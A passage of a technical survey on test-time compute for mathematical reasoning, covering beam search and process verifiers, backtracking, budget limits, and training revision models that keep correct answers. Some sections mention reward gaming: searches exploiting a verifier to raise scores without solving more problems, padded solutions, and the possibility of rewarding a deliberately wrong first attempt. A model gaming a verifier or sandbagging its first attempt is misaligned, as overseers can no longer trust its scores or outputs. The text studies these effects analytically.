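A second test covered only the first selection, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the share of problems on which the verifier kept a valid one barely rose, and sometimes fell. Failures were most common when few candidates were valid, which is when search should be most useful.

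### Why the two studies disagree about difficulty

Snell and colleagues (2024) found that beam search lowered the accuracy of submitted answers on easy problems and raised it on moderately hard ones. Yu and colleagues (2025) found the most harm on hard problems, but they measured coverage rather than accuracy, so both results can be true.

These invented figures show how the two measures can point in opposite directions:

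| Problems and method | Coverage | Conversion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, repeated sampling | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Easy, beam search | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Hard, repeated sampling | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Hard, beam search | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Compared with repeated sampling, search lowers coverage by only 3 points on easy problems and by 25 on hard ones, yet accuracy falls by 6 points on easy problems and rises by 5 on hard ones. Repeated sampling finds many correct answers to hard problems but often fails to select them, so losing some of them barely lowers accuracy if search leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. On easy problems, nearly every correct answer that search loses would have been submitted.

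The results at a sample size of 1 support this explanation. Coverage and accuracy are equal when there is only one finished answer, and the gains from search at that sample size were largest at levels 2 to 4. This is closer to the 2024 pattern, although search had the advantage of choosing among eight candidates at every step.

The studies also defined difficulty differently. Snell and colleagues divided problems into five equal groups by pass@1, which they estimated from 2,048 samples per problem. Yu and colleagues used the human-assigned levels that come with MATH. A level 5 problem can be easy for a particular generator, and Snell and colleagues found that their own groups predicted the effect of test-time compute better than the MATH levels did. But problems at higher levels are usually harder for models too, so the definitions alone probably do not explain the opposite results. The studies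 also used different verifiers and counted the budget differently, and either difference could contribute.

One experiment could separate these explanations. It would run best-of-N and beam search with the same generator, problems and number of generated tokens, at budgets from 4 to 256, using first a PRM trained on the generator's own rollouts and then a *Math-Shepherd* PRM. It would label each problem with its MATH level and pass@1 group, and report coverage, conversion and accuracy for every group.

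If the conflict comes from the choice of measure, coverage will fall most on hard problems and accuracy will fall most on easy ones under both definitions of difficulty. If it comes from the definition of difficulty, the pattern will change when the same results are regrouped using the other definition. If it comes from the verifier, the pattern will differ between the two PRMs.

### Pruning less and keeping paths apart

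The most direct way to avoid losing valid paths is to discard fewer paths. In Yu and colleagues' test of the first selection, keeping more candidates, up to 16, brought the verifier closer to a perfect selector, but a large gap remained. Generating more candidates while still keeping eight did not help and sometimes reduced coverage. With a fixed budget, this favours a smaller M, meaning fewer continuations of each kept candidate. At N = 16, changing M from 4 to 2 keeps eight partial answers instead of four. But this weakens the verifier's guidance, because more of the budget then goes to continuing bad paths.

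Checking less often also leaves fewer chances for a mistake. In the example with 20 selections, checking at every third step leaves about seven, and the survival rate rises from 54% to 81% if each check is as reliable as before. This fits Chen and colleagues' results with their strongest generator.

Separate trees, as in DVTS, prevent continuations of one overrated step from filling every place in the search. If each tree kept a valid path with probability 0.3 and the trees failed independently, four trees would give a 76% chance that at least one valid path survives. But the trees share a verifier, so their failures are not independent. If the verifier scores the correct method low, the search will probably discard that method in all four. In the Hugging Face results, DVTS did better than beam search mainly at large budgets, which suggests that the trees are independent enough to help when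 there are many of them.

### Choosing survivors at random

Yu and colleagues tried two ways to rely less on the verifier. The first, stochastic selection, randomly samples which candidates to keep, giving a candidate with verifier score v a weight of e^(v/T), where T is the temperature. The search almost always keeps the highest-scoring candidates when T is low and chooses almost uniformly when T is high. The second method completes each candidate once and uses the verifier to give the finished answer a score r. The search then ranks candidates by λr + (1 − λ)v, where λ sets how much the finished answer's score counts.

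They tested both remedies with DeepSeekMath and the outcome value model, and measured how often a selection kept at least one valid path. The table shows the change in this rate, in percentage points, compared with always keeping the highest-scoring paths. For the last two columns, the training data left out the MATH level used in the test.

| Remedy | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, not in training | Level 5, not in training |
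|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, T = 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random choice, T = 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random choice, T = 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| One completion, λ = 0.5 | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| One completion, λ = 1 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

At T = 10, if the scores lie between 0 and 1, the best candidate is only 1.1 times as likely to survive as the worst. This almost random selection still kept a valid path more often than selection by the verifier's ranking. One likely reason is that the eight highest-scoring candidates resemble each other and fail together, while eight chosen at random are more varied.

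However, these are gains in keeping a valid path, not in problems solved. Choosing survivors almost at random defeats the purpose of search, which is to concentrate the budget on promising paths. A temperature around 1 is a more sensible starting point, since it achieved most of the gain on MATH and still makes the best candidate up to 2.7 times as likely to survive as the worst.

Completing each candidate helped less than random selection and needs far more compute, because random selection generates no extra tokens. For ten-step answers with 50 tokens per step, a search with 64 candidates generates 32,000 tokens, and completing the candidates adds another 144,000.

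### Backtracking

Beam search cannot return to a partial answer it has dropped. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study an algorithm, VGB, that follows a single path but can delete its latest step. At each partial answer, it works as follows:

1. It gives each possible next step a weight equal to the generator's probability for that step multiplied by the verifier's score for the result.
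2. It gives the option of deleting the last step a weight equal to the verifier's score for the current partial answer.
3. Half the time it does nothing. Otherwise it picks one of the options at random, in proportion to the weights.

Suppose a partial answer scores 0.5, and the generator is equally likely to continue it with a step that raises the score to 0.9 or one that lowers it to 0.1. The two steps have weights of 0.45 and 0.05, and deletion has a weight of 0.5, so the algorithm moves backwards half the time. Now suppose the verifier overrates the partial answer at 0.9, and its continuations score only 0.2 and 0.1. Deletion then has a weight of 0.9 and the two steps total 0.15, so the algorithm moves backwards 86% of the time, which lets it abandon an overrated start once the continuations score badly.

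The proof deals with errors that build up over a long answer. In one example, the generator picks *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and an output is valid if it contains no *c*. The verifier is exact, except that it overrates any partial output ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. A sampler that only moves forward never writes *c*, but with ε = 0.1 it writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This bias is hard to notice in 100 letters, but in 10,000 it is almost five standard deviations, so the sampler produces outputs that a correct one hardly ever would.

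VGB avoids this because overrating a partial answer makes the algorithm more likely to enter it but also more likely to leave it, and in the long run the two effects cancel. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that finished answers appear with the correct relative frequencies if their scores are exact and every other score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value.

This takes extra compute. When the scores are exact, forward and backward moves are equally likely, so an answer with H steps takes on the order of H² moves instead of H, or roughly 100 instead of 10 for a ten-step answer. The bound on the number of moves also grows with (1 + ε)^4. That factor is 16 if scores are off by a factor of two, but more than 6 million if the verifier gives 0.01 to a step whose true value is 0.5. The guarantee is therefore useful when errors are small, even if there are many of them, but a few severe errors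 make it nearly useless, and those are the most likely to make a search discard a valid path.

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on generating bracket sequences, test cases for a Python function, and sentences without the letter e. On the bracket task, no setting of two forward-only methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety, even though those methods queried the generator about as often. On the Python task, both VGB and the forward-only sampler produced valid test cases, but VGB came closer to the correct distribution of lengths, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2.

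None of these tasks is a mathematics problem, and most of the measures assess variety or distribution rather than correctness. The stronger guarantee also requires an exact check of finished answers, which mathematics lacks. If the verifier overrates a wrong final answer, backtracking will still reach that answer too often. Backtracking is a promising way to recover from pruning errors, but these tests do not show whether it beats beam search on MATH at equal compute.

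### A stricter or more cautious verifier

When a wrong answer scores highest, changing the pruning does little. The verifier has to reject more wrong answers, and one way to achieve this is to require a second check. If two verifiers each have t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 and their errors are independent, requiring both to accept gives t = 0.81 and f = 0.01. At p = 0.1, the accepted answer is then correct 90% of the time instead of 50%. A second check adds much less if it misses the same cases as the first. For example, a second set of unit tests that also contains only integers would still have accepted the program that converted every number to an integer.

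A search could also estimate how uncertain the verifier is and rely less on its scores when uncertainty is high. Yu and colleagues suggest using uncertainty to detect verifier failures but did not test it. Qiao and colleagues' cautious combination of scoring heads is related. A search could use uncertainty to prune less when the candidates' scores are too close to separate. This would need separate testing, because a verifier can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low.

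### Stopping before the budget does harm

The verifier's scores cannot show when to stop sampling, because the best score keeps rising as the number of samples grows. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, found that the highest scores a reward model gave to sampled answers closely follow the upper end of a normal distribution. For a normal distribution, the best of 16 samples is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 256 is 2.8 above it. The best score rises this way whether or not the higher-scoring answers are correct.

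Li and colleagues use this regularity to guide a search. The search samples several partial answers, completes each one a few times, predicts which could produce the highest score, and uses the remaining compute on those. They report higher rewards than best-of-N with the same compute. But exploiting the verifier also raises rewards, so this result does not show that the search solves more problems.

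A safer way to set the limit is to run the search on held-out problems with known answers at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256, measure accuracy in each difficulty group, and take the smallest budget whose accuracy is not clearly below the best. Snell and colleagues chose their settings on one half of the problems in each group and measured accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves. If a setting did well on one half by chance, that result therefore didn't count towards its measured accuracy.

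Small drops in accuracy should be interpreted cautiously. Suppose that on 200 problems, going from 64 to 256 answers fixes six and breaks 14. The net loss is eight problems, or 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.5 problems. This result justifies testing more problems and staying at 64 answers in the meantime, since the larger budget has shown no benefit.

The held-out problems also have to resemble the ones the system will face. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, search lost more coverage on levels missing from the training data, so a search budget that is safe on familiar problems may be too large for new ones. Where wrong answers are harmful, the limit on search should also be based on net benefit, as in Stroebl and colleagues' study, and the system needs to be able to submit no answer.

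### Signs to monitor

| Sign | Likely problem | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier scores rise with the budget, but accuracy on held-out problems stays flat or falls | Verifier exploitation of either kind | Return to the last budget that improved accuracy |
| The finished candidates have lower coverage than independent samples at equal compute | The search is discarding valid paths | More survivors, fewer checks or separate trees |
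| Coverage holds steady while conversion falls | Wrong answers are getting the highest scores | Weighted selection or a second verifier |
| Later tries have a higher share of accepted answers that fail a stricter check | Only hard problems remain | A limit on tries, with no answer after it |
| Most finished candidates descend from one early step | One overrated step has taken over the search | Separate trees or random selection |
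| Solutions continue after the final answer, repeat steps or contain blank ones | The search is collecting high scores without making progress | Close solutions when they state an answer |
| Solutions are much shorter than the generator's ordinary ones | The verifier may be rewarding brevity | Compare scores and correctness at each length |
| The highest-scoring answer disagrees with the majority vote more often as the budget grows | The verifier may be overrating rare wrong answers | Check a sample of the disagreements by hand |

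The first four signs require known answers or a stricter check, so they belong in regular tests on held-out problems. The other four need only the search's records, so a running system can track them on every problem. Disagreement with the majority answer is the hardest of these to interpret, because the majority is often wrong on hard problems and a good verifier should sometimes favour a different answer.

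## Building a revision chain that keeps its correct answers

Beam search can discard a partial answer that would have succeeded. Similarly, a revision chain can overwrite a finished answer that was already correct. A useful revision model therefore has to fix wrong answers and leave correct ones alone.

### Why asking a model to check itself did little

The simplest chain needs no training. The model is prompted three times, first to answer, then to review its answer for problems, and then to answer again using the review. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, they tested it on the leading models of that year. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K grade-school math problems solved.

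| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

On multiple-choice questions about common sense, asking GPT-3.5 to review its answers once cut its accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them. They also tried three wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised accuracy above that of the first answers.

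Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the use of an answer key, which protected correct answers by stopping the process as soon as an answer was right. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, so it fixed about 35% of its wrong answers within two rounds. This is weak evidence that the model could find its mistakes, because a fresh attempt would also have fixed some of them.

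Another reported gain from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. In published results on a constrained-writing task, self-correction raised the score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

They conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Newer models may do better. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that a range of open-weight models often corrected them while continuing to write. But a model might never have made the planted error itself, so it may notice that error more easily than its own mistakes.

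### When a revision pays

Yang and colleagues write the effect of a revision as an accounting identity. Let p be the accuracy of the answers before revision, r the share of wrong answers that the revision makes correct, and d the share of correct answers that it loses. Then

gain = (1 − p)r − pd

The gain is positive only when

p < r / (r + d)

If revision fixes 20% of wrong answers (r = 0.2) and breaks 10% of correct ones (d = 0.1), it raises accuracy as long as fewer than 67% of the answers are already correct. Using an answer key to leave correct answers unrevised makes d zero, so any repair raises accuracy, as it did for GPT-3.5.

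In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured both rates for untrained revision in 29 open-weight models, using the benchmarks GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) and Corr2Cause (causal inference). Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows four cases, with the break-even accuracy calculated from Zhang's counts.

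| Model and benchmark | p | r | d | Break-even p | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.65 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.92 | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.94 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.87 | −1.1 |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their wrong answers, but the larger one broke only 5% of its correct answers, compared with 19% for the smaller one. The larger model still lost accuracy because it started with few wrong answers and many correct ones. The smaller model gained accuracy, but only 17% of its first answers were correct, far below its usual score on grade-school problems, so the second pass may mostly have made up for a poor first one.

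The wording of the request also changes r and d. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision instructions on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording did the least damage. Compared with it, more forceful requests to switch answers broke more additional correct answers than they fixed additional wrong ones.

Extra passes can help a model without further training, even when its self-critiques add little. In Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues' *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), the model writes eight answers, puts each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and takes a majority vote. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 29.4% for an ordinary vote over eight answers to 58.0%. Without the critiques, it still reached 55.6%. However, the full method generates 104 pieces of text per problem, including critiques, while the ordinary vote generates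 eight, so the 29.4% and 58.0% results come from unequal compute budgets.

### Training a revision model

Snell and colleagues took the failures of 2023 as a reason to train the skill directly. They wanted examples in which a model sees wrong answers and then writes a correct one. Qu and colleagues had collected such examples by letting a model make several attempts in sequence, but Snell and colleagues found this too expensive to run. They assembled the sequences from independent answers instead:

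1. Sample 64 answers to each training question and drop those without a valid final answer.
2. For each correct answer, draw a number from zero to four at random. This is how many wrong answers will precede it.
3. Find the wrong answer closest to the correct one in character edit distance (the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other) and place it last, directly before the correct answer.
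4. Fill any remaining places with wrong answers chosen at random.
5. Fine-tune the model to produce the correct answer, with the wrong ones in its prompt. The model does not train on writing the wrong answers.

Pairing answers by edit distance is meant to make the correct answer look like a correction of the last wrong one. If the last wrong answer to the algebra problem computes all three terms correctly but adds them up to 5, the best partner is a correct answer with the same three lines, ending in 14/3. The model can then learn to copy what is right and change what is wrong. With randomly paired answers, it might learn to ignore the earlier attempts and start again. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is an imperfect measure, since two solutions can share most of their wording and still differ in the idea that matters.

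Examples with no wrong answers in the prompt teach the model to make a first attempt. A question that the model never solved in 64 tries contributes no examples, because every example must end with a correct answer. The hardest problems are therefore missing from the training data.

Researchers normally stop training when the error on held-out examples starts to rise, but Snell and colleagues found that versions of the model saved well after that point were much better at revising. The held-out examples came from the original model and no longer resembled the fine-tuned model's own attempts. The team chose a version from slightly after the error began to rise.

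At test time, the model conditions each revision on only its latest four attempts. Snell and colleagues ran four chains of 64 answers for each test question and measured pass@1 at each position. Pass@1 rose gradually along the chain and kept rising beyond the four revisions used in training.

### The 38% reversal

The same model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision. Snell and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where every earlier attempt was wrong, so the model learned to always change the previous answer. At test time some earlier attempts are right, and the model changes those too.

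With d = 0.38 and the same r = 0.2 as before, the break-even accuracy falls from 0.67 to 0.34. A chain that starts below this accuracy can still improve for a while. Suppose 20% of first answers are correct and both rates stay constant along the chain. Accuracy then climbs towards r/(r + d), where repairs and losses cancel, and levels off. The last column shows how many chains have produced a correct answer at least once.

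| Answers in the chain | Latest answer is correct | At least one answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 28% | 36% |
| 4 | 33% | 59% |
| 8 | 34% | 83% |

This is how pass@1 can rise along a chain that loses more than a third of its correct answers at every step. The figures in the last column are optimistic because they assume the same r for every problem. A real test set contains problems that the model will almost never repair, and coverage on those barely grows.

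### Choosing among all the answers

Snell and colleagues addressed this by selecting an answer from the whole chain instead of always submitting the last one. A selection rule can recover a correct answer that the model later replaced. After four answers in the example above, 59% of chains contain a correct answer but only 33% end in one. Selection does better than submitting the last answer if it picks a correct answer in more than 57% of the chains that contain one. After eight answers, that threshold falls to 41%.

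Snell and colleagues used two selection rules. One is weighted best-of-N, which adds up the verifier's scores for each distinct answer in the chain and selects the answer with the highest total. Suppose the algebra chain goes 8/3, 5, 14/3, 14/3, 5, ending on a wrong answer, and the verifier scores these answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The totals are 1.5 for 14/3, 0.7 for 5 and 0.2 for 8/3, so the rule selects 14/3.

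The other rule is a majority vote, which ties here between 14/3 and 5. Voting works badly on short chains because they contain too few answers to produce a clear winner. With several chains, the verifier picks the best answer within each chain, then chooses among those picks with a second round of weighted selection. For voting, Snell and colleagues found it better to pool the answers from all the chains and count once.

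Agreement within a chain is weaker evidence than agreement among independent answers, because the model can copy its previous attempt. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "attractor" for a set of answers that a sequential method rarely leaves once it gets there. The study tested three methods with three untrained models on three benchmarks of mathematics and games. On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four rounds. For the two methods that work on one answer at a time, the figure ranged from 23.3% to 73.2%.

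An attractor does no harm if it contains the correct answer. But Rance and colleagues estimate that at least 7.7% of attractors held only wrong answers on problems where another run of the same method ended in an attractor with a correct one. When a chain keeps repeating a wrong answer, each repeat adds to that answer's total, so weighted selection can favour it. Switching to a different language model partway through a run reduced the chance of getting stuck by an average of 21.2 percentage points.

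A system can also protect correct answers by not revising them. Zhang trained a small classifier, or gate, that uses the first answer to determine whether to request a revision. With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% for first answers, 72.3% when the model revised everything and 86.0% with the gate. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate blocked the whole improvement. Zhang describes the gate results as exploratory. One advantage of a gate over selecting from a finished chain is that it saves the compute for the revisions it skips.

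### A verifier for revised answers

Choosing an answer from a chain requires a verifier that can judge revised answers. Snell and colleagues had trained a PRM on the original model's answers for their search experiments, but it worked less well on the revision model's answers. They trained a new ORM on revised answers, and it selected correct answers more often than the PRM did.

They suspect distribution shift again. The comparison also changes the type of verifier, but that probably isn't the cause, since the PRM beat an ORM at judging the original model's answers. They chose an ORM only because labelling the steps of revised answers for a new PRM would have taken too many resources.

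The new verifier takes the earlier attempts as input along with the answer it is scoring, so it has the same information as the revision model, and this improved results slightly. Even when the verifier did not have the earlier attempts, choosing from a chain of revisions did slightly better than choosing from the same number of independent answers, so the advantage of revising does not come only from the verifier's extra input.

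Anyone who retrains a revision model should therefore expect to retest its verifier, and perhaps to retrain it.

### An attempt at reinforcement learning that failed

Snell and colleagues also tried to improve the revision model with ReST-EM, a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which a model generates attempts and trains on the successful ones. They generated 64 chains of up to five answers for each MATH training question and stopped each chain at its first correct answer. Then they fine-tuned the original model on the correct answers, balancing the data so that chains of different lengths were equally common.

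The model trained on data from its own chains got substantially worse as its chains got longer. Snell and colleagues hypothesize that this data strengthened spurious correlations, so the model failed to learn how to revise. They suggest collecting the data in a more offline way, from a fixed source instead of the model in training.

Another possible reason, which they did not test, is that the new data didn't teach the model to leave a correct answer alone. Every chain stopped at its first correct answer, so the data still contained no example of a correct answer followed by another attempt.

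### Rewarding repairs and penalising losses

The obvious remedy is to add examples in which the earlier answer is already correct. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH with two attempts per problem. They fine-tuned the model with STaR, which trains on the model's own successful repairs, and with Pair-SFT, which trains on a wrong answer paired with a correct answer to the same question. Pair-SFT is close to Snell and colleagues' method. They compared both with their own method, SCoRe. They report repairs and losses as shares of all problems, and the table converts these to r and d.

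| Training | p | r | d | Break-even p | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.526 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.24 | −11.2 |
| STaR | 0.554 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −14.2 |
| STaR with correct-to-correct examples | 0.536 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.58 | +0.4 |
| Pair-SFT | 0.524 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.62 | +1.8 |
| Pair-SFT with correct-to-correct examples | 0.550 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| SCoRe | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.02 | 0.86 | +4.4 |

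The added examples protected correct answers but also suppressed repairs. STaR's repair rate halved, and the Pair-SFT model stopped changing the correctness of any answer. Plain Pair-SFT was trained without any correct first answers, yet it turned only 7% of correct first answers into wrong ones. This rate is not directly comparable to Snell and colleagues' 38%, because the models and prompts differ, but leaving correct first answers out of the training data does not by itself force a reversal rate that high.

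Kumar and colleagues found a second problem with fine-tuning on fixed data. As training went on, the Pair-SFT model got better at correcting a stored set of first attempts but worse at correcting its own, because its mistakes had come to differ from the stored ones.

Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts avoids that mismatch, but the ordinary version failed for another reason. The models drifted towards making their first answer as good as possible and then repeating it, which earned as high a reward on the training problems as learning to revise.

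SCoRe discourages this in two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can then improve only by revising. In the second stage both attempts earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and the second attempt also earns a bonus:

bonus = α × (reward of second attempt − reward of first attempt)

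Here α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the totals for the two attempts are:

| First attempt → second attempt | Total without the bonus | Total with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 3 |
| Right → right | 2 | 2 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |

Without the bonus, changing a correct answer to a wrong one gets the same reward as correcting a wrong one. With the bonus, the correction gets a higher reward, higher even than giving two correct answers. This could in principle reward a deliberately wrong first attempt, but that does not seem to have happened, since first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

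On the 500 test problems, SCoRe's revisions fixed 29 answers and broke seven, a net gain of 4.4 points. The gain fell to 2.6 points without the bonus and to 2.2 points without the first stage. On the HumanEval programming tasks, revision raised the accuracy of a version trained from Gemini 1.0 Pro from 52.4% to 64.6%. It fixed about 32% of the wrong answers (r ≈ 0.32) and broke about 6% of the correct ones (d ≈ 0.06).

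After the ReST-EM failure, Snell and colleagues recommended moving away from the model's own data. Kumar and colleagues argue instead that a model has to learn from its own mistakes, with a separate safeguard against settling into a useless habit. Kumar and colleagues have stronger evidence because they removed the parts of their method one at a time. Replacing the reinforcement learning in the second stage with STaR lowered accuracy after revision from 64.4% to 58.4%. However, they trained only one revision per problem and warn that later ones may work less well, so SCoRe's low loss rate may not hold over a chain of 16.

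### Trained self-correction since 2024

Later methods focus more on the decision to revise. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) names two from 2025, S²R and ReVISE, as successors to SCoRe. S²R uses two stages of reinforcement learning and separates checking an answer from correcting it. Bilal and colleagues describe ReVISE as training a model to check its answer and then either stop or refine it. Stopping when the answer passes the check should lower d if the check is reliable.

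The tendency to repeat the first answer also appears outside mathematics. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart. After supervised training alone, the model's revisions lowered the score on average. When half of the reinforcement learning used single attempts, the model repeated its first output in 63% of samples and revision improved the score by only 0.05%. The best version optimised the second attempt first and then both attempts, the same order as in SCoRe.

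*Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) reports counts from which we can calculate both rates. Its model answers questions about audio and was trained with supervised examples and preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. The model revises within a single response, after writing something like "let me listen again". In 1,132 such responses, it corrected 99 of 408 wrong answers and spoiled 56 of 724 correct ones, so r is 0.24 and d is 0.08. The model started at an accuracy of 0.64, below the break-even accuracy of 0.76, and gained 3.8 points. These rates cover only responses in which the model rechecked unprompted, and it might do worse if prompted to recheck every answer.

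## Splitting a budget between longer chains and more chains

A revision model can spend a budget of 16 answers on one chain of 16, four chains of four, 16 single attempts, or anything in between. Longer chains give the model more chances to repair an attempt but leave room for fewer fresh starts.

The split also changes how long generation takes and how much text the model rereads. With 500-token answers, four parallel chains of four answers take as long as writing 2,000 tokens and require rereading 12,000 in total. One chain of 16 answers takes as long as writing 8,000 tokens and requires rereading 27,000.

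### Choosing an answer from several chains

With a verifier, Snell and colleagues apply weighted selection twice, first within each chain and then among the answers kept from each. The kept answer is the highest-scoring one that reaches the chain's winning result. Here is an invented example for the algebra problem, whose correct answer is 14/3:

| Chain | Results and scores | Kept answer |
|---|---|---|
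| 1 | 8/3 (0.2), 14/3 (0.8), 8/3 (0.2), 8/3 (0.3) | 14/3 (0.8) |
| 2 | 5 (0.5), 5 (0.5), 5 (0.5), 5 (0.5) | 5 (0.5) |
| 3 | 8/3 (0.3), 8/3 (0.2), 14/3 (0.6), 5 (0.3) | 14/3 (0.6) |
| 4 | 8/3 (0.4), 5 (0.3), 8/3 (0.3), 5 (0.2) | 8/3 (0.4) |

In the second stage, 14/3 wins with 1.4, against 0.5 for 5 and 0.4 for 8/3. A single weighted vote over all 16 answers would have selected 5, with a total of 2.8, mostly because the second chain repeated it four times. Two-stage selection gives each chain one entry in the final vote, so repeating a wrong answer within a chain doesn't give it more weight in that vote.

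Majority voting has no scores to break ties, so it pools the answers from all the chains instead. With eight chains of two answers each, voting within each chain first would produce a tie wherever the two answers differ. Pooling made accuracy change much more smoothly with the budget, but a chain that gets stuck on one answer adds a vote for it with every repetition.

### The 2024 sweep

Snell and colleagues first compared the two extremes by having their revision model write either N first attempts in parallel or one chain of N answers. The chain performed slightly better with both verifier selection and majority voting.

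They then fixed the budget and varied the split. With verifier selection, accuracy tended to rise as more of the budget went into longer chains, but at larger budgets the best split lay between the extremes. For a budget of 128 answers, they also separated the results by difficulty:

| Problems | Best split with the verifier | Best split with majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | One long chain | The split hardly matters |
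| Harder | A mixture | A mixture |

Their explanation is that revision is a local search, which improves answers that are already roughly right, while parallel sampling is a global search, which tries different approaches. Easy problems mostly need fixes to an existing answer, but hard ones may also need a new approach.

The evidence that a mixture works best on harder problems is stronger than the evidence that one long chain works best on easier ones. When the verifier is used to select the answer, the selection rule changes with the split. One chain of 128 answers and 128 single attempts both use an ordinary weighted vote over all the answers, while every split in between sends only one answer per chain to the final vote. This difference could help or hurt mixtures for reasons unrelated to revision. But a mixture also did best on harder problems under majority voting, which counts all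 the answers whatever the split.

On easier problems, one long chain had an advantage only when the verifier selected the answer. The verifier also receives earlier attempts in the chain as input, so part of the advantage may come from better scoring. Chains still did slightly better without that input, but this was measured across all problems, not on the easier ones separately. With majority voting, the correct answer is probably already the most common one on most easy problems, which would explain why the split hardly matters there.

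The best split also depends on the revision model, since longer chains only hurt the version trained with ReST-EM.

### A toy model of the choice

A simple calculation with invented success rates illustrates why difficulty could matter. It assumes perfect selection, so accuracy equals coverage.

Suppose each chain starts on a workable approach with probability h and never changes approach. On a workable approach, the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 and each revision with probability 0.3. On an unworkable one, every attempt fails. For c chains of length L,

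coverage = 1 − [1 − h(1 − 0.9 × 0.7^(L−1))]^c

The inner bracket, 1 − 0.9 × 0.7^(L−1), is the chance that a chain on a workable approach produces at least one correct answer. Multiplying it by h gives the chance that any given chain does. With a budget of 16, the results are:

| Chains × length | Coverage, h = 1 | Coverage, h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 1 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| 8 × 2 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.991 | 0.45 |
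| 2 × 8 | 0.995 | 0.34 |
| 1 × 16 | 0.996 | 0.20 |

With h = 1, every chain has a workable approach and only has to carry it out. A revision is three times as likely to succeed as a first attempt, so the longest chain does best. With h = 0.2, a single chain fails at least 80% of the time however long it is. Sixteen single attempts avoid that limit but include no revisions, so short chains with some revision do best.

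The formula also implies that extra compute should go into more chains of the same length. With N answers there are N/L chains, so the chance that all of them fail is [1 − h(1 − 0.9 × 0.7^(L−1))]^(N/L). The length L that minimizes this chance does not depend on N, apart from rounding. For h = 0.2, the best length is three answers per chain, whether the budget is 15 answers or 1,500.

Even at h = 0.95, the best length is only about six. In this model, one long chain is best at a large budget only if a workable approach is practically certain. A high h alone therefore doesn't explain Snell and colleagues' result for easier problems, where one chain of 128 did best. Other possible factors are the verifier's extra input and chains that change approach.

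Real chains sometimes change approach. In one of Snell and colleagues' examples, the problem asks how many ways seven people can sit around a table if no two of three named people can sit next to each other. The model's first attempt takes a wrong approach and gives 840, the second gives 216, and the third reaches the correct answer, 144, although its explanation is muddled.

The model leaves out several other things:

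- Selection makes mistakes, and a chain can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which leaves coverage unchanged but makes the correct answer harder to select.
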